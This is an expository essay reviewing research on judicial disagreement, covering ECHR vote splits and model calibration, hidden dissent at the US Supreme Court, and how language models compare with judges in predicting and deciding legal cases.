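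Most pairs had a unanimous vote of 7–0 or 3–0, and only 1,207, or about 7%, had a split vote. About 60% of the split chamber votes were 6–1.

The judge elected for the accused state sits on the chamber, and legal scholars cited by Xu and colleagues have found that these national judges dissent more often than others when the court finds a violation. In some cases, a 6–1 vote may therefore consist of six near-certain votes and one fairly predictable dissent, rather than the votes of seven judges who each had a one-in-seven chance of dissenting. The vote share is 0.86 either way.

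### What goes with disagreement

Xu and colleagues adapted a taxonomy from *From Dissonance to Insights* to sort the reasons judges disagree. In that study, two human-rights lawyers read the facts of 40 cases and highlighted the words that supported their own predictions. They agreed only weakly on which words to highlight, with an average kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

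The taxonomy separates causes of disagreement that lie in the case from those that lie in the judge. Judges may disagree because the law allows more than one reading, which is common under a Convention whose drafters deliberately kept it flexible. The account of the facts may be long or unclear, or the case may turn on social and political circumstances that no precise rule covers. Judges also differ in legal training, national background and values, and both their views and the case law change over time. The taxonomy includes carelessness too, though the researchers expect it to matter little at this court. These causes overlap, since whether an applicant counts as "vulnerable", for example, depends on both the circumstances and the judge.

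Xu and colleagues tested four of these ideas with rough proxies. They compared the average entropy of the votes, which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for 6–1, 0.60 for 5–2 and 0.68 for 4–3.

| Feature of the case | What it stands for | Entropy without it | Entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Key case" | Unsettled law | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| State with a high reputation | Political context | 0.48 | 0.51 |
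| Vulnerable applicant | Social context | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Grand Chamber | Range of personal values | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Each year the court designates some judgments as key cases, often because they deal with new and complex legal issues. The researchers therefore expected more disagreement in key cases than in other judgments, but they found less. The experts they consulted suggested that the court chooses key cases after the judges have voted and prefers those on which they agreed. A disputed judgment is a poor model for later cases because future applicants can build on the dissent.

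This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. About 93% of all pairs have an entropy of zero, so averages near 0.50 are possible only if the comparison left out the unanimous votes. The comparison therefore measured how evenly the judges split once they had split, while the experts' explanation is mainly about whether they split at all. The difference is also so small that moving one split vote in ten from 5–2 to 6–1 would produce it. Some of it may come from panel size. A lone dissenter among the Grand Chamber's 17 judges gives an entropy of only 0.22, so if the Grand Chamber decides a large share of the key cases, that alone will lower their average. Or the judges may have worked harder to agree on cases they knew would be influential, and the lower figure would then partly reflect hidden dissent.

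Of the other rows, the one for high-reputation states has the strongest statistical support (p = 0.00002), although the difference is small. The researchers grouped western, Nordic and Mediterranean states together and compared them with central and eastern European ones. The gap for vulnerable applicants is the largest, but it is based only on cases about torture and inhuman treatment, and its reported p-value of 0.006 looks like a misprint. The t-value beside it, −1.89, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

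### A model that was too sure of itself

For the prediction tests, Xu and colleagues used LegalBERT, a small language model pretrained on legal text. They gave it the facts of each case and the articles the state was alleged to have violated, and trained it to predict which violations the court had found. They repeated the training from three random starting points and averaged the results. The test set held 1,575 pairs from 2017 to 2019, of which 112 had split votes.

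The model's F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100, was 69.3 on unanimous pairs and 53.7 on split ones. The researchers also measured how difficult each pair was for the model. They trained a second copy on outcomes alone, with the text left blank, and calculated how much the text raised the probability of the recorded outcome:

PVI = log₂ (probability with the text) − log₂ (probability without it)

PVI stands for pointwise V-information. A PVI of 1 means that the text doubled the probability, and a negative value means that the text lowered it. The average was 0.77 for unanimous pairs and −0.12 for split ones, so the text made predictions slightly worse on average for split pairs.

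Within the split pairs, however, there was no clear relationship between the model's difficulty and the degree of disagreement. The correlation between PVI and vote entropy was −0.068, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with 112 pairs the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.12. Most of the split votes were also 6–1, so the degree of disagreement varied little.

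The next table gives the calibration results, multiplied by 100, with ECE measured against the court's outcomes and DistCE against the judges' vote shares.

| Measure | Original model | After temperature scaling | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all pairs | 23.75 | 2.99 | 22.32 |
| DistCE, all pairs | 26.23 | 36.60 | 25.84 |
| DistCE, unanimous pairs | 25.10 | 37.23 | 24.70 |
| DistCE, split pairs | 41.03 | 28.28 | 40.72 |

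The original model was badly overconfident, but the missing votes were not the main reason. Its ECE was almost the same on unanimous pairs alone (23.32) as overall, and a majority label discards no recorded dissent on those pairs. Overfitting is a likelier cause, perhaps together with change over time. In a separate set of chamber cases about fair trials, compiled by Steging and Zbiegień (2025) in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, the share with a violation fell from 87% before 2015 to 70% afterwards. A model that had learned the old rate would predict too many violations in the later cases even without overfitting.

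### Why scaling moved the model away from the votes

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the error in confidence but increased the distance from the judges' votes by ten points. Most of that increase comes from how DistCE treats unanimous votes, so the result is weaker support than it first appears for the worry that correcting a model against outcomes makes it worse at representing disagreement.

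Suppose a model picks the right outcome for 75% of unanimous pairs and is always 99% confident. Its ECE is 24. Its distance from the votes is 1 point when it is right and 99 when it is wrong, an average of 25.5. If its confidence drops to 75%, which matches its accuracy, the ECE falls to zero, but the distance becomes 25 points when it is right and 75 when it is wrong, an average of 37.5. The real averages for unanimous pairs are close to these hypothetical ones, at 25.10 and 37.23.

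A model thus gets a better DistCE score by being too confident when the judges agree with one another and it can't predict which way they will go. A measure based on squared distance would have improved in the same example, from 0.25 to 0.19. The rise from 26.23 to 36.60 is therefore poor evidence that scaling made the model worse at capturing disagreement. Any correction of this model's overconfidence would produce roughly the same rise on a court that is unanimous 93% of the time.

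On the split pairs, scaling seemed to help, cutting the distance from 41.03 to 28.28. Xu and colleagues rightly discount this improvement. The fitted temperatures were 5.5, 5.8 and 5.5, high enough to turn a confidence of 99% into about 70%. The scaled probabilities are therefore clustered near the middle, even though the votes were mostly 6–1 for a violation or 6–1 against. Scaling removed the worst misses, but it also left fewer predictions within 15 points of the actual vote.

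Much of the improvement on lopsided votes comes from a smaller penalty for getting the outcome wrong. On a 6–1 vote, scaling increases the error from 13 to 16 points if the model was 99% confident in the majority's answer, but reduces it from 85 to 56 points if the model was 99% confident in the lone dissenter's answer. A model that answered "fifty-fifty" to every case without reading it would do about as well. Its average error would be between 24 and 30 points, since 60% of the split votes were 6–1 and the rest were 5–2 or 4–3.

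Training on the vote shares barely changed anything because only 960 of the 14,513 training pairs had a split vote, and for most of those the soft label differed from the hard one by a single judge in seven. Averaged over the whole training set, the targets moved by between one and two percentage points. Singh and colleagues found larger gains on annotator datasets that contain far more disagreement.

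Training on vote shares showed some sign of a benefit on the validation set, which covers 2016 and 2017. It cut the distance on split pairs from 40.91 to 35.40 and raised F1 on those pairs by about two points, but on the test set F1 fell from 53.7 to 46.2. Xu and colleagues suggest that later judgments may have settled questions that had divided the judges during the training period, so the model learned to predict disagreement on questions that were no longer disputed. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since one set has 135 split pairs and the other has 112.

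Correcting the database improved accuracy more than using the votes did. On the test set, the same model scored an F1 of 63.9 when trained on the earlier data and 68.0 when trained on the corrected data. A developer with limited time would have done better to check which articles the applicant alleged had been violated.

These results come from one small model and its close relative, BERT, on a court where recorded dissent is rare. They show that this small model was overconfident and could not distinguish a 6–1 case from a 4–3 case. Showing that vote counts are useless for training would require data from a court that splits more often.

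### Facts written by the court that decides

These experiments leave out more than the votes. The "facts" given to the model are a section of the judgment itself, which the court issues when it announces the result, so no lawyer has that text while the case is pending.

According to *From Dissonance to Insights*, the section is written by registrars, the court's legal staff, who each summarise and frame the parties' submissions in a somewhat different style. The framing may reflect the outcome. According to *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022), the court sometimes highlights particular facts to show that a case resembles or differs from a precedent. A judgment that finds a violation may dwell on the national authorities' failures, while one that finds none may dwell on their efforts to comply.

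A model can learn such cues, and its accuracy and confidence will then overstate how well it would do on a case that is still open. The ECE of 2.99 after scaling does not rule this out, because it was measured on the same kind of text. A lawyer who typed in a client's own account would be giving the model text quite unlike its training data.

This could also hide disagreement. If the facts section is written to fit the majority's reasoning, a judge who thought other facts mattered has to put them in a separate opinion, which the model is never given. A 4–3 case might then read much like a 7–0 one, which may be part of why the model could not gauge how divided the judges were. However, registry staff usually prepare the documents that the judges work from, so some of the framing exists before anyone votes. The size of the leak is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by giving a model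 the parties' filings, which the court makes public unless its president restricts access, and comparing the results.

The facts section can also leave out points that the parties conceded. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the facts of *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a Turkish prisoner, and concluded that there was strong support for finding the state's interference unlawful. The court had accepted that the interference was lawful because neither party disputed the point. That concession was probably in the parties' submissions, which the model did not receive.

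### Larger models and new uses of the votes

Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on recent freedom of expression cases. They chose recent cases because the model had memorised older judgments, especially famous ones, though about half of the new cases could still have fallen within its training period. In the 22 cases they evaluated, the model's accuracy was 77% or 82%, depending on the prompt. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%, at most one case fewer than the model got right. The model did no better even though the researchers had also given it the list of precedents the court cited in its reasoning, another part of the judgment that nobody has in advance.

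The study covers too few cases to show how well such models predict the court, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 before it was finished. Raina and colleagues count vague conclusions among the model's most serious failings, because the court's own conclusions are always firm. That is a fair criticism of a draft judgment. But a judgment has to sound firm even when the judges split nine to eight, so a developer who trained a model to match the court's tone would teach it to hide doubt.

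Steging and Zbiegień used the judges' individual votes. They trained Longformer, a model that can read longer documents than BERT, on fair-trial cases from before 2015 and tested it on later ones. Their main concern was that chamber outcomes are provisional, because the Grand Chamber can overturn them. They therefore compared nine ways of handling chamber cases in training, including using the majority's decision, the average vote, each judge's vote as a separate example, and only the unanimous cases.

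They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and, on their scale, 100 for perfect prediction. On 871 later chamber cases, models trained on the majority label scored 14.4, those trained on the average vote 14.5, those trained on separate votes 16.2, and those trained only on unanimous cases 15.2. These differences are within the variation between training runs. In principle, the average vote and the separate votes give the model the same target if both use the cross-entropy loss, so the gap between their scores is a fair indication of the noise.

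Predictions for a single case varied far more. For one ordinary chamber case, the average prediction of a violation was 0.02 for models trained only on unanimous cases, and 0.93 for models trained on a rule that counted a case as a violation if at least one judge voted for it. An applicant would get opposite advice from two models with similar overall scores. Steging and Zbiegień picked this case to illustrate the problem, and models this close to guessing may be unstable however the cases are labelled. Still, researchers may be tempted to train only on unanimous cases to get clean data, and here that produced a model that was almost certain about a case on which the judges had disagreed.

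*The Craft of Selective Prediction* (2024) studies models that may give no answer when their confidence is low, and *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) offers a benchmark for predicting the damages that the court awards. Neither Raina and colleagues nor Steging and Zbiegień compared a model's probabilities with the share of judges who voted each way, so the 2024 result has not yet been tested on a large model.

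Such a test would be easy to get wrong. Muscato and colleagues note that language models asked for a spread of opinion tend to give the same few answers, such as 90% to 10% or 80% to 20%. At this court, a model that always answered 90–10 would be within five points of every 6–1 vote whose direction it guessed correctly, so it would appear to predict judicial disagreement well. The test would have to include unanimous cases to check whether the model's answer changes. It would also need judgments too recent for the model to have memorised, and those are scarce. In SV-ECHR, a thousand cases from 2017 to 2019 yielded only 112 split pairs.

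## The US Supreme Court: private votes, published votes and what models recall

The judges in Strasbourg keep their deliberations secret, so outsiders cannot compare their initial leanings with their final votes. At the US Supreme Court, some justices wrote down their colleagues' private votes, and scholars have since read those notes.

After hearing a case, the court's nine justices meet alone, in a meeting called the conference, to discuss it and cast a first vote. One justice in the majority then drafts an opinion, which the others can join, try to change or dissent from. The court publishes only the final votes. Some justices recorded the first votes in docket books, which Urofsky's *Introduction* (2015) describes as little notebooks that used to come with a lock and key.

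### Divided at conference, unanimous in print

For decades, political scientists explained the court's early unanimity by a "norm of consensus", under which justices who disagreed in private signed a common opinion anyway. Epstein, Segal and Spaeth (2001), in *The Norm of Consensus on the U.S. Supreme Court*, objected that nobody had produced systematic evidence of such a norm. They argued that if it existed, the justices would sometimes have split at conference and then published a unanimous decision. They found this pattern in the docket books of Morrison Waite, chief justice from 1874 to 1888.

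The gap between private and published votes was large under Chief Justice William Howard Taft. Post (2001), in *The Supreme Court Opinion as Institutional Practice*, counted 1,554 full opinions from the 1921 to 1928 terms. In 84% of them, every participating justice joined the opinion and nobody wrote separately. Only about 50% of the cases had been unanimous when the justices voted privately at conference.

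At least 34 cases in every 100 must therefore have gone from a divided private vote to a unanimous opinion, which is 40% of the unanimous opinions. If a developer built soft labels from the published votes, two in five of the labels showing full agreement would come from cases where the justices had privately split. The figure is approximate. The surviving docket books that Cushman lists in *Inside the Taft Court* start only with the 1922 term, and some of the "divided" votes may include justices who passed because they were undecided.

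Some justices changed their votes because they had changed their minds. In *McCarthy v. Arndstein* (1924), about whether a bankrupt person could withhold financial papers that might incriminate them, the conference voted to reverse the lower court. Louis Brandeis, who was assigned the opinion, studied the case and decided that the lower court was right, and all his colleagues then joined him. A model trained on that conference vote would learn a view that the justices later gave up.

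Other justices gave way without being convinced. When Harlan Stone circulated an opinion in a 1929 railroad case, Edward Sanford replied that he regretfully could not agree with part of it, but the court still published it as unanimous. Taft told Oliver Wendell Holmes about another opinion, "I come in and shut my mouth."

Cushman examined 117 of the Taft Court's major cases. When justices changed their votes after conference, by far the most common change was from dissenting or passing to voting with the majority. Even a justice's final vote did not always reflect their view of the law. By 1925, five sitting justices believed the court had been wrong to strike down a minimum wage for women two years earlier. The ruling survived because four of the five followed it out of respect for precedent.

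The missing disagreement also biases the record in one direction. Taft, Holmes and James McReynolds appear more sympathetic to civil rights and liberties in the published opinions than in their conference votes. Training a model on more published opinions would not fix this, because the error doesn't average out.

The practice continued after Taft. *Vote Fluidity on the Hughes Court* (2016) finds that in the 1934 to 1936 terms, justices who had served on earlier courts still tended to join the majority after losing the conference vote. Walker, Epstein and Dixon (1988), in *On the Mysterious Demise of Consensual Norms*, date the practice's collapse to the early 1940s. According to Post, only 27% of 507 opinions in the 1993 to 1998 terms were unanimous.

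A model trained only on published votes would learn that cases were far more contentious in the 1990s than in the 1920s. This is partly true, because the Taft Court had to decide many routine appeals that the modern court can decline. But if the justices of the 1920s had stuck to their conference votes, their unanimity rate would have been about 50%. Their habit of joining the majority after conference could therefore account for more than half of the difference between the published unanimity rates of 84% in the 1920s and 27% in the 1990s.

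### The cost of dissenting

Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, use "dissent aversion" for the reluctance that sometimes keeps a judge from dissenting despite disagreeing with the decision. A dissent takes time to write, the majority may have to spend time answering it, and its author will soon have to sit with the same colleagues again. But it might influence later cases. If judges weigh these burdens against that possible influence, they should dissent less often when the burdens grow, even if they disagree as often as before.

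The three researchers studied the Supreme Court's opinions from the 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms and a random sample of 1,025 opinions that the federal courts of appeals published around 1990. They also gathered data on workload, which affects how burdensome it is to dissent, and on how often later courts cited each majority and dissenting opinion, which indicates the benefit of dissenting. The appeals sample included only 80 dissents. Appeals judges have heavy caseloads and usually sit in threes, so dissent aversion would lead to a low rate. But the rate may also be low because many of their cases are easier than those the Supreme Court chooses to hear.

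The early 1920s provide another rough test, because dissent suddenly became riskier for the whole Supreme Court. In 1922 Senator Robert La Follette proposed letting Congress override the court's constitutional rulings. The next year Senator William Borah proposed requiring at least seven justices to agree before the court could strike down an act of Congress. Critics pointed to published dissents as proof that the justices were choosing policy rather than applying law. Unanimity rose from 72.8% in the 1921 term to 91.1% in the 1922 term, stayed very high through the 1925 term and then fell, after La Follette lost the 1924 presidential election. In 1924 Brandeis told Felix Frankfurter, then a law professor, that the whole policy was to suppress dissents.

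Post presents the connection as speculation, and a change of membership could explain much of the initial jump. Three justices left in 1922, including John Clarke, who had joined the court's opinion 87% of the time. His successor joined it 97% of the time. Such changes were sometimes deliberate. Taft advised President Harding not to nominate the New York judge Cuthbert Pound, partly because Pound was "a great dissenter". A vote tally can't show how often people passed over for that reason would have dissented.

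Even the 16% depends on a rule that lets judges publish dissents. Louisiana's constitution banned this from 1898 to 1921, and some courts elsewhere still publish no dissents.

### Opinions that sound surer than their authors were

Votes don't record doubt, and the accompanying opinions often hide it. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that this happens partly without the judge noticing. People reason from facts and premises to a conclusion, but the emerging conclusion also changes how they see the facts and premises. By the end, the chosen side seems to have more support than it did at the start.

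Simon and colleagues (2004) describe an experiment by Holyoak and Simon in which participants decided a dispute after receiving different information about one point. As expected, more of them decided for the side that the information favored. But their views on all the other points shifted too, including points that had little or nothing to do with the one the researchers had changed.

If judges think this way, a case that at first seemed nearly even can seem clear by the time they write the opinion. Asking them afterwards how difficult it was would then reveal little of their earlier doubt, which is another reason to record members' views before they discuss a case.

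Judges might also exaggerate on purpose, to make a ruling easier to accept. Simon and Scurich (2013), in *Judicial Overstating*, tested whether one-sided opinions have this effect on lay people and found that they don't. Readers rated the judges and their decisions more highly when the opinion admitted that both sides had a case. Simon and Scurich conclude that overstatement comes from how judges think, not from an attempt to persuade. The experiment can't fully establish that, because judges may believe that certainty persuades even if it doesn't, or may be writing for lawyers and lower courts.

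Some of Taft's letters suggest that he, at least, did it deliberately. Post recounts that Taft asked Holmes to revise a draft because it would "create an impression of doubt", and Holmes did. In another case, Stone had written that federal courts "will ordinarily follow" state courts' interpretation of state statutes. Holmes thought they always should, so Stone took out "ordinarily". In a third case, Taft dropped the constitutional part of an opinion, on which he had worked all summer, to win over his colleagues.

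A language model trained on the published opinions has none of these drafts, so it can learn the firm tone without learning which cases were close.

### Predicting a justice from a profile

Published dissents are in the training data too, so a model could in principle learn both sides of a divided case. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models on 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one opinion of the court and one dissent. The models were given a summary of the facts and a yes-or-no question on which the two opinions disagreed, and had to predict how an unnamed justice would answer.

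With no information about the justice, the models gave the court's answer in 90.88% of cases on average. Always giving the more common answer, "yes" or "no", would have matched the court in 57.27% of cases.

The researchers then added a profile of the justice's legal philosophy. They used a model to rate each of the justice's earlier opinions on fourteen questions, such as whether the opinion followed a law's text or its purpose, and averaged the ratings to make the profile.

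| Justice to predict | Accuracy without a profile | Accuracy with a profile | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the court's side | 90.88% | 82.94% | −7.94 |
| In dissent | 9.12% | 40.55% | +31.42 |
| Both | 50% | 61.74% | +11.74 |

Without a profile, overall accuracy has to be 50%, because the model gets the same input for two justices who disagreed. The profiles contained real information, since a meaningless addition to the prompt might have narrowed the gap between the first two rows but would have left overall accuracy at 50%. Still, given the profile of a justice who had dissented, the models predicted 59% of the time that this justice would agree with the court.

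Zheng and colleagues describe the answers without a profile as mostly recall, but they did not run a test that would separate recall from reasoning. Recall seems the most likely explanation, because the court had decided all of the cases by June 2025, roughly a year before several of the models came out, and its rulings get wide coverage. Other clues may have helped a little, since the people who wrote the fact summaries knew the results, as the registrars in Strasbourg do, and the Supreme Court tends to reverse the decisions it chooses to review. But these clues seem unlikely to explain 91% accuracy on cases that divided the justices.

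Recall may also explain some of the gain from the profiles. If a model recalls that the conservative justices won a case, it only has to infer from the profile whether the justice is a liberal. In a version that gave recent opinions more weight, leaving out the question closest to political ideology reduced the gain only from 11.9 to 10.1 points. But the remaining questions include one on whether the Constitution's meaning is fixed, which also tends to separate conservatives from liberals. Testing the models on new cases, or with invented profiles, would show more clearly how much of the gain comes from recall.

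The models' answers seemed to reflect disagreement more when the models were reading opinions. Three law-trained annotators had answered the same fourteen questions about each opinion in the test cases. All ten models chose "unknown/hard to say" more often where the annotators disagreed. So the 91% doesn't show that these models can't identify a difficult legal question. Predicting the outcome of a known case may not require assessing how difficult it was.

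A profile built from published opinions also omits whatever those opinions leave out. A profile based on Taft's opinions would make him look more sympathetic to civil liberties than he was at conference, and it would miss anything that influenced him besides his stated reasons.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took more care to prevent recall. They selected 500 cases from the federal courts of appeals in which three-judge panels had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case, changed the names and presented the best arguments for both sides with equal strength. The researchers then asked three models from 2024 which party should win, twenty times per question. They set the models to always choose the most probable next word, which should make the answers identical.

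| Model | Questions on which its answer changed | Answers that matched the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The paper reports that the first two models did slightly better than chance and Gemini 1.5 did worse, with a margin of error of about one point. That margin is correct only if the 10,000 answers from each model are independent, but they are repeated answers to 500 questions. With 500 independent questions, the margin would be about four points, so none of the three models was clearly better or worse than chance.

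Even a very good model might not score much higher, because two-to-one decisions limit accuracy in the same way as the posts on which three annotators split.

An expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair gave different weight to the same arguments. In one commercial speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers were inconsistent on that question.

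A model's consistency doesn't show that a question is easy. One judge in three had disagreed in every one of these cases, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all twenty times on 89% of them. Inconsistency is not a good measure of difficulty either, because the three models mostly changed their answers on different questions, and with the randomness switched off, the changes may come from tiny differences in how the servers do their arithmetic. A lawyer would probably still prefer the model that changes its answer least.

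Pairs of models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers, far more than any of them agreed with the court. They may have learned from similar texts, or o1's summaries may have favored one side despite its instructions. Someone who polled these three models in place of a panel would have seen too much agreement. The models are old, so newer ones may well behave differently.

### When the right holding is missing

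Published opinions cite the authorities a judge found and relied on. They seldom mention searches that found nothing, so a model trained on them has few examples where the right answer is absent.

Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. CaseHOLD removes each passage's short statement of what the earlier case decided, called its holding, and the model must pick it from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

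Six ordinary language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 questions. Four "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of text, did so in 30% to 61%. In a smaller trial, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also had to state its confidence. When none of the holdings was correct and it picked one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91%.

Recall played a limited part here, and Demir tested for it directly. Given the citation of the earlier case but not the passage, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it could clearly recall many of the cases. But replacing all the case names and citations with invented ones lowered the ten models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, which suggests they could mostly answer from the passage. The same check would be useful for the study of judge profiles.

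Demir also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 such questions with their correct answers. After this training, the model picked a holding 38.1% of the time when none was correct, up from 21.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.504 to 0.023. The approximate counts below, calculated from the published percentages, help explain how both could happen.

| Question and answer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
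|---|---|---|
| No correct holding, model picked one | 364 | 636 |
| No correct holding, model answered "none" | 1,306 | 1,034 |
| Correct holding present, model picked it | 1,011 | 2,947 |
| Correct holding present, model picked another | 516 | 435 |
| Correct holding present, model answered "none" | 2,117 | 262 |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered "none" to about 64% of all questions, although "none" was correct for only 31% of them. It avoided many wrong picks by often picking nothing. Assuming it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94%, but it was right only 43.6% of the time, which explains its very high ECE.

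After fine-tuning, the model picked a holding more than twice as often. It made more wrong picks where no holding was correct, but 73% of the holdings it picked were right, up from 53%. Its overall accuracy rose to 74.9%, and its confidence now closely matched its accuracy.

A well-calibrated model can still pick wrong holdings often. If it gives one holding a probability of 0.45, "none" 0.40 and the other options 0.15 together, it will pick that holding and be wrong in 55% of such cases. ECE measures whether the 0.45 is accurate, but the rate of wrong picks also depends on how sure the model must be before it picks a holding. Demir trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to match the probabilities of a decision model called Jev. This copy's ECE was almost the same, at 0.025, but it picked a wrong holding in 31.2% of the questions without a correct one. It also answered "none" in 24.6% of the questions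 that had a correct holding, compared with 7.2% for the copy trained on correct answers.

Training on hard labels for the correct answers did not make this model overconfident. The model saw each training example only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise it. This fits the earlier argument that overconfidence about outcomes comes mainly from overfitting.

Good calibration also lets the user reduce wrong picks. A lawyer could have the software withhold its pick whenever the probability of "none" exceeds, say, 0.2, and look up those cases by hand. This would work reasonably well with the fine-tuned model. Given a random question without a correct holding and a random question with one, the model assigns "none" a higher probability on the first about 89% of the time.

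Another remedy is to accept an answer only when two models agree. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and a decision model from Perplexity, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the correct holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A lawyer filing a brief would probably accept that, since a judge may fine them for a wrong citation, while an unnecessary check only takes time.

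## Language models and federal judges given the same appeal

Docket books and letters preserve some of what Supreme Court opinions left out, but nobody can look up a motive that a judge never wrote down. Researchers can detect such a motive indirectly by giving many judges the same case and changing one detail at random. Any difference in rulings between the versions then comes from that detail or from chance, whatever reasons the judges write.

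### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from the case of Momčilo Perišić, chief of staff of the Yugoslav army. An international tribunal had convicted him of aiding war crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. The only legal question in the appeal was whether it is enough for a conviction that the aid helped the criminals, or whether the helper must have "specifically directed" it at the crimes. Each judge had 55 minutes with the trial judgment, the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute and one earlier decision.

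Some judges received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and the others received one that did, which supported reversal. The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while Borislav Vuković ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither defendant's attitude had any obvious bearing on the legal question.

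The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but never mentioned what kind of man the defendant was.

Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools and reported the opposite result in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024). The students responded to the precedent but not to the defendant.

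In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each version of the materials 25 times. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of them. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Most of the figures are derived from differences that the paper reports.

| Precedent | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
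|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports conviction | Horvat (sympathetic) | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Supports conviction | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Supports reversal | Horvat (sympathetic) | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Supports reversal | Vuković (unsympathetic) | 88% | 61% | 72% |

A formalist judge decides by the legal rules alone. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, policy and their own values. On this test, GPT-4o and the students were fairly formalistic and the judges were not.

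The evidence that sympathy moved the judges is weaker than the headline suggests. Almost all of it comes from the first two rows, each of which contains only about eight judges. The judges also upheld Horvat's conviction half as often when the precedent supported it as when it didn't, which neither law nor sympathy can explain. Spamann and Klöhn later corrected the votes of three judges who had voted to reverse but gave reasons for upholding the conviction. The corrections probably explain why the gap between the defendants is only about 37 points in these data. They are sensible, but they rely on the judges' stated reasons over their votes, and the study gives grounds for doubting those reasons.

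The weak effect of precedent has held up better. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave a similar appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and found no effect of precedent. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2023) reviewed the few direct tests of whether law influences judges and called the effect "puzzlingly weak". They also warn that when an experiment leaves much of the variation unexplained, the cause could be law or something else.

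A developer can't simply add "sympathy" to the record as the missing reason, because the experiment doesn't identify which judges sympathy influenced. Those judges may not have noticed its influence themselves, just as they may not notice that they become more certain as they write.

### What GPT-4o wrote, and what prompts could change

GPT-4o's decisions resembled the students', but it justified them differently. It cited precedent in 99% of its rulings, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. It never discussed policy, which came up in 16% of the judges' reasons and 63% of the students'.

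The 100 rulings came from repeated runs of one model, so they measure how consistent that model is, not how much judges' opinions vary. When Posner and Saran repeated the runs with the same settings, 24 of the 100 rulings changed.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant. When they told it to rule as a legal realist in the version where it had always upheld Horvat's conviction, it upheld the conviction again and defended the rule with moral and policy arguments. Yet it could predict that other judges would depart from the rule. Given Lon Fuller's 1949 article about trapped cave explorers who eat a companion, in which five fictional judges disagree, it predicted that two of the five would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would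 abstain.

They also asked the model how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. It answered 18 in three versions and 17 in the fourth. These answers are close to the real judges' overall rate of about three quarters, but they barely vary between versions, while the judges' rate ranged from 40% to 100%. Similarly, some of the models that predicted annotators' votes got the general level of agreement right but did not identify the disputed items.

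Whether the defendant was Horvat or Vuković affected GPT-4o's conclusions under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran treat this as bringing the model closer to the judges. By their own description, though, the model approved of the conviction more often for the sympathetic defendant, whereas the judges had tended to do the opposite.

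### Newer models on the same appeal

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with six newer models, each at two randomness settings, and reran GPT-4o at two other settings. In 12 of these 14 runs, the model's rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

Some of the newer models were more formalistic than the students. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students by 33 points on average and from the judges by about 59. According to the table above, a model that always followed the precedent would differ by about 35 and 58 points. Gemini 3 Pro must therefore have ruled almost entirely by precedent, unlike the students.

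The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but its rulings depended too much on the randomness setting to reflect a realist judicial philosophy. At one setting it tended to rule against the precedent, and at the other it tended to follow the precedent and also favoured the sympathetic defendant.

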